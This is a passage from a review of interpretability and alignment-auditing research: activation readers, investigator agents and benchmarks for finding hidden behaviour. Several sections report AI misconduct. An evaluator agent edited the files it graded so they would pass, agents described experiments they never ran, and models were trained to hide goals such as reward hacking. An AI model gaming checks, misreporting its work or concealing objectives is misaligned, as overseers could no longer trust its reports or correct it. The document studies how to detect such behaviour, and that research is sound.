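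Another control is to ask the oracle the same question without any activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with facts that Qwen, a Chinese model, censors. The oracle gave the facts more readily without activations than with them. It was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also reports that an oracle couldn't identify what confused a model about a logic puzzle with missing information. Oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, and could detect that someone was steering a model before the steering showed in its text.

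Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the trouble to the training questions. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them rewards guessing. The researchers instead split a model's written reasoning in two and train the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Some failures were also less serious than they looked. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no", but the probability it assigned to "yes" still separated the cases well (AUROC 0.83).

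They also suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, their oracle was right 46.6% of the time from a single token's activations. When they took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but this meant discarding four fifths of the cases. However, repetition only catches errors that vary between answers. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles fine-tuned on one concept lost the ability to name that concept, although a simple probe could still find it inside them. These oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers.

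### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A question gives the reader a cue to guess from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question, and with it the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the target model. The "verbaliser" receives one token's activations h and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The "reconstructor" receives only that text and tries to compute the original activations. If its result is ĥ, the verbaliser's reward is:

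reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Both copies first train on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to the token, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Training on the reward then raises this to 60–80%.

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible clue, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data and find examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The researchers also tested whether descriptions match something the model uses. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered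 the model with the difference between them. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In an auditing game, an AI agent found the root cause of a planted behaviour more often with these descriptions than with an SAE.

A description can earn the reward without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while misdescribing it, just as someone can use the wrong name and still make clear whom they mean. Results from an independently developed version of the method illustrate the difference. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this version's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

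In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in descriptions from the four open-model versions that Anthropic released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The percentages somewhat overstate the problem, because a correct statement about what the model is planning would also lack support in the text, but this doesn't explain the invented names.

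The same descriptions still carry information. Lek and colleagues tested this by replacing each description with one of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". Early in training, a judge model was about two to three times as likely to answer correctly with the right description as with the replacement, and after a few hundred training steps it was three to eleven times as likely. But invented claims and badly written passages became more common over the same training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

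One cause may be that the reward ignores some true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than before and the verbaliser gets no reward. Lek and colleagues therefore also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy leaves "up" and "right" as the only possibilities, the word "horizontal" identifies the direction as right. In three models, this kept the gain in information and slowed the growth in invented claims, but did not remove them.

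Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting the general theme of a description over its details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They confirmed both rules only for claims about the source text. Claims about what the model believes or intends matter most in a safety audit, but there is no source text to check them against.

### Performance in exchange for mechanism

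Descriptions of a model's activations do not explain how it computes its answer. In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand, but the researchers needed an attribution graph to check that this earlier result influenced its answer. Researchers also cannot tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a given sentence.

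Transluce's decoder gives up less transparency, because each answer depends on a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The researchers gave the decoder concepts from harmful requests that Llama refuses, and asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, although Llama's refusals usually cite users' safety. A concept related to law and responsibility was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This shows that the concept was present, but not that it caused the refusals.

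Developers can improve a model that describes activations by using more data and computing power, without first having to understand the target model better. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixtures across twelve combinations of model and test, and the largest and most varied mixture was best in ten. With the number of examples held at 400,000, a more varied mixture still did better on most measures, and increasing the number to a million improved results further. But the quality of Transluce's concepts levelled off at around 100 million training tokens. To keep improving Anthropic's reconstructions at a steady rate, developers have to multiply the amount of training at each step. Better reconstruction may also bring few other benefits. The Opus 4.6 version's score on simple classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%.

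Running a reader can also take a lot of compute. Anthropic's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so using it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. That much compute is hard to justify if the transcript already contains the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this by having a language model predict how a change to the prompt would alter the target's behaviour, with or without access to oracles, Anthropic's descriptions or SAEs. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that activation-based tools add nothing to such predictions beyond the model's written reasoning. Bauer and colleagues also concede that reading the reasoning is often enough, and expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it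 down.

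## Agents that run the investigation

Someone who uses an activation reader still has to decide what to ask it and whether to believe the answer. An investigator agent does much of this work. It is a language model that forms hypotheses about another model, runs experiments on it, and reports the results. Such agents developed from a simpler procedure for labelling neurons.

### Explain, simulate, compare

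Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises the method in three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads pieces of text along with the neuron's activations on them, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
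2. Simulate. GPT-4 predicts from the description how active the neuron would be on each token of a text.
3. Compare. The description's score depends on how well the simulated activations match the real ones.

The score is essentially a correlation. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

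Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "Porsche". Its activations on the four words of "Porsche beats Toyota again" are 8, 0, 0 and 0. GPT-4 has described it as a neuron for car makers, so the simulation predicts 8, 0, 8 and 0. The averages are 2 and 4, and the description's score is the correlation between the two sets of values, 32 / √(48 × 64) = 0.58. The description "Porsche" would score 1, even if the simulation predicted 4 instead of 8, because correlation ignores scale.

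Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Even a high-scoring description only predicts when a neuron is active. A neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and its description would be the same either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in and found that they had high error rates and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model handled the concepts described.

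The low scores are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the methods have improved. The original project took an early step towards agents when it had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise its description using the neuron's activations on them, which raised scores.

### The parts of an investigation

In the 2023 procedure, researchers fixed every step in advance. In 2024, Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, an early system without this restriction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes how MAIA designed its own experiments and used the results to refine its hypotheses.

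A more recent case shows the whole loop. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked agents to find the SAE entry that best represents a given concept. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 handled the concept "cat" roughly as follows:

1. Question. Which of the dictionary's 131,072 entries best represents the animal?
2. Tool. The agent can submit texts of its own and see which entries are active on them, and how strongly.
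3. Hypothesis. One entry had an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats, so it might be the right one.
4. Experiment. The agent wrote texts that contain the letters "cat" but no cats. The entry reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter".
5. Revision. The entry evidently detects the letters, so the agent rejected it and chose another.
6. Report. The agent submitted the number of its chosen entry, which happened to be the one human experts had picked.

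Other agents follow the same loop with different tools. The simplest tool is prompting, where the agent chats with the target model and looks for odd behaviour. An agent can also steer the model, train a probe, or query an activation reader. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent tools for activation patching and viewing attention patterns, and asked it to explain what each part of a known circuit does. In every round, the agent had to interpret the latest results, write three to five hypotheses, and choose the next experiments. For example, it tested an attention head that seemed to pick out the recipient of a gift by replacing the people in the prompt with a company and its client.

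Developers also have to decide how much freedom to give an agent. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that explains SAE features by writing examples that should and shouldn't activate them, then steering the model with those features to check their effects. Its developers considered giving it full programming access to the SAE but chose a few well-defined tools, which were cheaper. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a second loop that searches for features worth explaining. Goodfire recently used this kind of loop to describe neurons.

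### What the agents find

In 2025 Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Anthropic had earlier given teams of people the same challenge. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

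According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If independent runs each succeed 13% of the time, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Extra runs could therefore explain an increase of this size without any agent investigating better, as long as the system can recognise a right answer among several wrong ones.

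Anthropic built two other agents in the same project. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

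These figures may overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal model that it used for testing. Although it took precautions, the result may not carry over to other models. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of targets, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Its agent keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using only ordinary chat, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. A run counted as a success if one of up to ten final guesses was right, but in a real audit nobody would know which guess to believe.

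The agents in SAEScientist-Bench used ten models available in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Tan, He and colleagues compared the agents' choices on 20 concepts with those of human experts. The scores below have a maximum of 100, except the overall score, which includes a third measure, the prominence of the agent's entry relative to the expert's.

| Measure | Best agent | Expert's choice |
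|---|---|---|
| Telling texts with the concept from other texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Bringing the concept into the model's answers by steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding entries that detect a concept, but much worse at finding ones that control it. Part of the steering gap may exist because the benchmark used different rules to set the steering strength for agents and experts. The agents were also inconsistent, choosing the same entry in all three attempts on only 20–55% of the concepts, depending on the model.

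Many of the mistakes came from misreading results rather than from poor experiments. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was looking for an entry on Portuguese text and wrote sensible matching sentences in three languages. It then chose an entry that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was looking for an entry on patients' symptoms. It chose one with an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

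*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more of the research to do. A person supplies a topic, and separate agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiments with a library of 32 methods, check the results, and decide what to revise. In one investigation, the agents studied how a small model, Pythia-1B, separates facts from other people's beliefs. Disabling one attention head cut the model's accuracy on what someone believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while its accuracy on the facts stayed at 0.71. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on beliefs to 1.00. This is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different heads, because general damage to the model would have harmed both.

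The same team had Mechanist test claims from 16 published papers without access to the papers. Human experts rated how reliably it conducted the experiments and gave it 83–92%, depending on the aspect. These scores were about 9–13% higher than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which in one experiment replaced the required steering method with another. The scores don't measure how many of the findings held up. On claims about safety, Mechanist scored only 67%.

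### Why checking is now the bottleneck

Ordinary coding agents can already run interpretability experiments on request. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck has therefore moved to reviewing the results and deciding whether to trust them. Some of the reports Tan's group examined described experiments that were not in the code. One agent "validated" a circuit only by checking that the parts it had named were on the list it had been given, without running any test on the model.

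AuditBench ran its agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. The researchers could score these automatically because they had planted the answers. In a study by Tan's group, people took 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of research. At that rate, checking 11,000 investigations without known answers would take one person roughly 12 years of full-time work.

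Tan's group has built an agent, MechEvalAgent, to do some of this checking. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe how it examines a project's plan, code and data as well as its report. It makes three kinds of check:

- Coherence: the code must carry out the plan, and the conclusions must match the recorded results.
- Reproducibility: the code must run, and a fresh agent that has not seen the report must reach the same results from the plan and code.
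- Generalizability: the finding must hold in a new setting, such as another model or new data. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable test.

The researchers tried it on 30 projects. Agents had carried out 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open-ended questions. The other ten were published work by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. A project counted as failing an item if it failed in any of three evaluation runs, and one item was whether the code repeated itself, so these figures don't measure how often findings were false. They also pool the work of agents and people, so they don't show that agents are less reliable.

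One agent tried to replicate the circuit that picks the indirect object in a sentence. It reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. In another replication, the agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this in its report. The score was 0.66, and it improved to 0.72 on the full data. The human projects also had faults, such as a published robustness test with no code.

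Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It usually checked an agent's project in under 30 minutes and a person's in about an hour, while the experts took more than three hours on a person's project. It agreed with the experts over 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code, which suggests that a polished report is a poor guide to whether the experiments were sound.

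There are reasons not to rely on MechEvalAgent alone. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, until the researchers restricted its access. Tan said in the talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

Published findings are also an unreliable standard for grading an agent, because the model may have memorized them. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations of six circuits with those of human researchers, and the agent did fairly well. But its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the head numbers. To test whether the agent was using the experimental results, the team mixed them with shuffled ones. Performance changed little until the results were about 70%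 noise, then dropped sharply. Memory alone can't explain the drop, though it may have helped the agent before that point.

Sometimes the human answer was the doubtful one. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

The team therefore tried a check that needs no human answer. If an agent groups two attention heads because they do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. In four of five circuits, groupings that did well on this test also tended to match the experts' groupings. Haklay and colleagues present the check as a proof of concept. It tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

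### Whether agents make the choice of method less important

A company might not need to choose between circuits, dictionaries and activation readers if an agent can use every approach. Barez proposes such an agent in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda that does not present a working system. Barez argues that no single method is best and that the agent should try several in parallel, predict their side effects, and choose the one that corrects an error with the least damage.

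AuditBench offers some support for this view, because different tools exposed different behaviours. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, access to activation oracles raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. Another model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. An agent discovered this with a tool that has the target model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. A team using only one of these tools could easily have missed one of the behaviours.

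But agents often fail to benefit from a good tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an agent and checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The agents tended to use a tool five or ten times and then return to ordinary chat. They also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising its importance. Similarly, when Haklay and colleagues used an agent to study circuits, it averaged 14 tool calls for each component but did no better than a single pass in which Claude read a fixed set of results from the same tools.

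Better models may fix some of these problems, but they can't recover information that a tool has lost. An agent that searches a dictionary can find only the entries it contains, and if absorption has stopped a "city" entry from responding to San Francisco, the agent will miss that case too. If an activation reader produces false details, an agent that queries it more will get more of them. In a study from the Anthropic fellowship programme, such readers did not help agents predict a model's behaviour.

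The best reply to this objection is that agents can check one tool against another. In Anthropic's bottled-water case, the interpretability tool's reliability hardly mattered because the agent tested the idea in conversation. A faulty tool can still be useful for generating hypotheses if an independent test rules out the bad ones, much as faulty SAE entries can still help researchers discover concepts. This works for anything that shows up in behaviour, but less well for claims about what a model intends or whether it suspects it is being tested, where every available tool may miss the same things.

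Agents make comparing methods less work, so a company that uses them has less reason to commit to one method early. It still has to decide which tools to build and check the agents' results, and the amount of checking grows with every investigation they run.

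## Testing the approaches against each other

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on tasks they chose. Since 2025, several groups have published benchmarks that compare rival methods on the same task. Methods trained on labelled examples, or methods that need no access to the model's internals, usually perform best, but the ranking varies by task.

### Steering and concept detection

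*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect whether a text contains a concept and how well they make a model bring that concept into its answers. The tests used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, so each concept had an entry in an SAE's dictionary that supposedly represented it.

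Methods that need training received 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained it. The simplest of these methods, difference in means, computes one direction:

w = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

Projecting new activations onto w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activations steers the model towards it.

In the steering test, Gemma answered unrelated instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

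score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, learns to detect and steer at the same time.

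| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did worse than difference in means at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to the automatic labels, and the detection results support that explanation, since choosing entries with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well, so detection was not a demanding test for a method that could learn from examples. Choosing entries this way also did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering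 was even clearer for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that separates two sets of texts evidently does not always change what the model writes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They mainly changed how entries were chosen and labelled. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for entries that were active on much of the text in posts with a given tag and seldom elsewhere. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of entry and tag. They also say they changed the method by setting the steering strength separately for each entry, but Wu and colleagues report having done that too.

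With these entries, SAE steering of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored close to the 0.6 or so that AxBench reports for LoRA, and matched it on several forums. Prompting was still better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with randomly chosen entries and their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench, so the improvement came from choosing and labelling entries differently.

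The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA or difference in means on their own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts, so these were probably easier. They also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

The reply shows that some SAE entries steer well and that people with labelled data can find them, which overturns the impression that SAE entries are generally bad at steering. AxBench's practical conclusion still holds, because prompting still works better and anyone with labelled data could also use a supervised method. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. In one of their examples, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French while an alcohol entry was active, then warned the user about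 excessive drinking. They consider steering more useful for checking entries' labels, because an entry that makes a model write about alcohol probably represents alcohol.

### Locating circuits and variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task. The tasks included completing a sentence with the indirect object, doing arithmetic, and answering multiple-choice questions. The four models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

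In the first half of the benchmark, a method ranks the connections between a model's parts by importance. The researchers keep the top 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on, and measure the faithfulness f of each circuit, which is 1 if it matches the full model. If k is the share of connections kept, the distance from the full model is:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The best possible distance is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. This measure keeps a lucky choice of circuit size from improving a method's score.

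Activation patching measures the effect of each connection directly, but needs a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, with the same kind of formula that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. The version that averages over several points between the two inputs was the best method overall. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its distance was 0.03, compared with 0.02 for exact patching. In Qwen 2.5, however, its distance was 0.02, compared with 0.49 for exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

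The benchmark also includes a model trained to use a known circuit, so that the rankings can be checked against the right answer. On this model, the winning method had an AUROC of 0.71. A cruder version, which replaces activations with averages instead of values from a contrasting prompt, scored 0.78, although its distance in GPT-2 small was a poor 0.29. A method can therefore be better than another at reproducing behaviour but worse at recovering the mechanism. This result comes from a single artificial model, but no other part of the benchmark has a known circuit.

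Later in 2025, three teams entered new methods in a competition on the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from combining the scores of several methods and from discarding connections whose effects were inconsistent. There was no clear winner, and some results depended heavily on the model. On the indirect-object task, one new method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen.

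The second half of the benchmark tests claims about where a model stores an intermediate result. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might compute whether to carry the one. To test a proposed location, the researchers run the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copy only the activations at that location into the run on 17 + 25. If that location holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

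The best method, distributed alignment search, learns new directions from examples of these swaps. For SAEs, the researchers instead learned which dictionary entries to swap, and they also learned which individual numbers in the activations to swap. The table gives two typical results, averaged over layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 8B | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B |
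|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the task | 77% | 75% |
| Selected numbers in the activations | 66% | 66% |
| Selected SAE entries | 58% | 64% |
| The whole list of activations | 46% | 48% |

Distributed alignment search trains on the same kind of swap that the test measures, so its lead is expected. The comparison between the middle rows is fairer because both methods used the same selection procedure. The SAE brought no benefit there, and for most of the variables tested, its entries were no better than the raw numbers it is supposed to improve on. However, as with probing, the researchers had chosen the concepts in advance, and SAEs have the least to offer in that situation.

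No method convincingly located the carry, and results in Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not use a carry variable at all, in which case failure was the correct result.

A high score can also mislead. In the later competition, one team passed the directions through a nonlinear function and raised the score for continents in Llama from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues caution that such very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain. Probes powerful enough to learn a task themselves have the same problem.

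### Comparing dictionaries with one another

These benchmarks used existing SAEs. People who train new ones also need to know whether a change to the method has improved the dictionary. They have mostly used a proxy for quality, which is how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active entries. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this proxy predicts results on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data and scored them in eight ways. One test checks whether changing a few entries can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French. Another checks whether suppressing entries removes hazardous knowledge of biology while preserving the model's other knowledge.

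Reconstruction accuracy alone was often a poor guide for choosing an SAE. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than the leading designs, but in the usual range of sparsity they did best on five of the eight scores, including the one based on Paris. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and entries that were easier to describe, but with most designs they were worse at keeping separate concepts in separate entries, probably because of feature splitting and absorption.

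Most of the other scores are also proxies. Removing biology knowledge is the test closest to a practical use, and the original design performed about as well on it as newer ones, despite having the worst reconstructions. This evidence is thin because Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available test sets. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so the SAE that scores best in this benchmark may still be a worse choice than a simpler method.

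*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from the benchmark, which Chanin had helped build. The two that failed both involve removing the entries most relevant to one concept. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that relies on an irrelevant concept, such as gender when identifying professions, and measures how much of this bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation measures how much more the removal harms the classifier for the chosen concept than classifiers for other concepts. When Chanin removed 500 entries, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin also generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and built a perfect dictionary for a quarter of them. This dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

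Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs are on the two failed measures. The other three are on the Paris test, absorption (which Chanin did not audit) and probing with few entries, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker but still reasonable.

Smaller differences are much less trustworthy. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each, changing only the random seed. On several measures, a different SAE scored best each time. The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets from the earlier study of SAE probes, but even that measure didn't separate such similar SAEs well. Developers usually compare small changes like these, and if they train each version only once, they may adopt a change that scored better only by chance.

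### Finding hidden behaviour

In all these tests, the researchers specify what the method should look for. In an auditing game, by contrast, one group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective.

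The game showed that people with auditing tools can uncover an objective a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to tell which tools matter most. In another game that year, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh every time, so Anthropic next gave the Marks model to its investigator agents. AuditBench then extended this approach to 56 models.

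Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of a Llama model for each of 14 behaviours. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing a model with that behaviour, then trained the model not to confess, in either a milder or a stricter way. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in most conditions.

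With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message, a technique from the Marks game (53.2%)
- continuing an answer whose opening words the tool had supplied (51.6%)

None of these needs access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were taught through documents and trained in the milder way. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty was the worst option, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, because it led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

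The winning tool also benefited from how the researchers had planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own flaw is likely to reproduce such documents when it continues raw text, and the tool succeeded on these models more than 80% of the time. Its gains were modest on models taught through conversations and largely disappeared under the stricter training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on that hardest group.

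The runs also show why a tool that works alone may not help an agent. When no second model wrote prompts for them, agents never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the assisted version reliably exposed. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. An SAE gave the agent a good clue by showing it entries about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer agents may already make better use of such clues.

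### Why the rankings don't settle the choice

The table lists the leading method for each task, with a comparison and the date of the result.

| Task | Best method | Baseline or comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Difference in means, 0.942 | Word counts, 0.914 | January 2025 |
| Steering towards a concept | Prompting, 0.894 out of 2 | Difference in means, 0.239 | January 2025 |
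| Steering with selected SAE entries | Prompting | SAE, close to AxBench's LoRA score | May 2026 |
| Separating concepts in a dictionary | Matryoshka SAE | Six other SAE designs | March 2025 |
| Locating a circuit | Averaged attribution patching, distance 0.03 in GPT-2 small | Random circuit, 0.75 | April 2025 |
| Locating a variable (position of the right option, Llama) | Nonlinear alignment search, 81% | Selected raw numbers, 66% | November 2025 |
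| Finding a planted behaviour | Text continuation with assisted prompts, 58.0% | Ordinary chat, 35.5% | February 2026 |

No approach performs best on every task, and a method's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Prompting is a good first choice for controlling a chat model, for example, but it doesn't help find where the model stores an answer.

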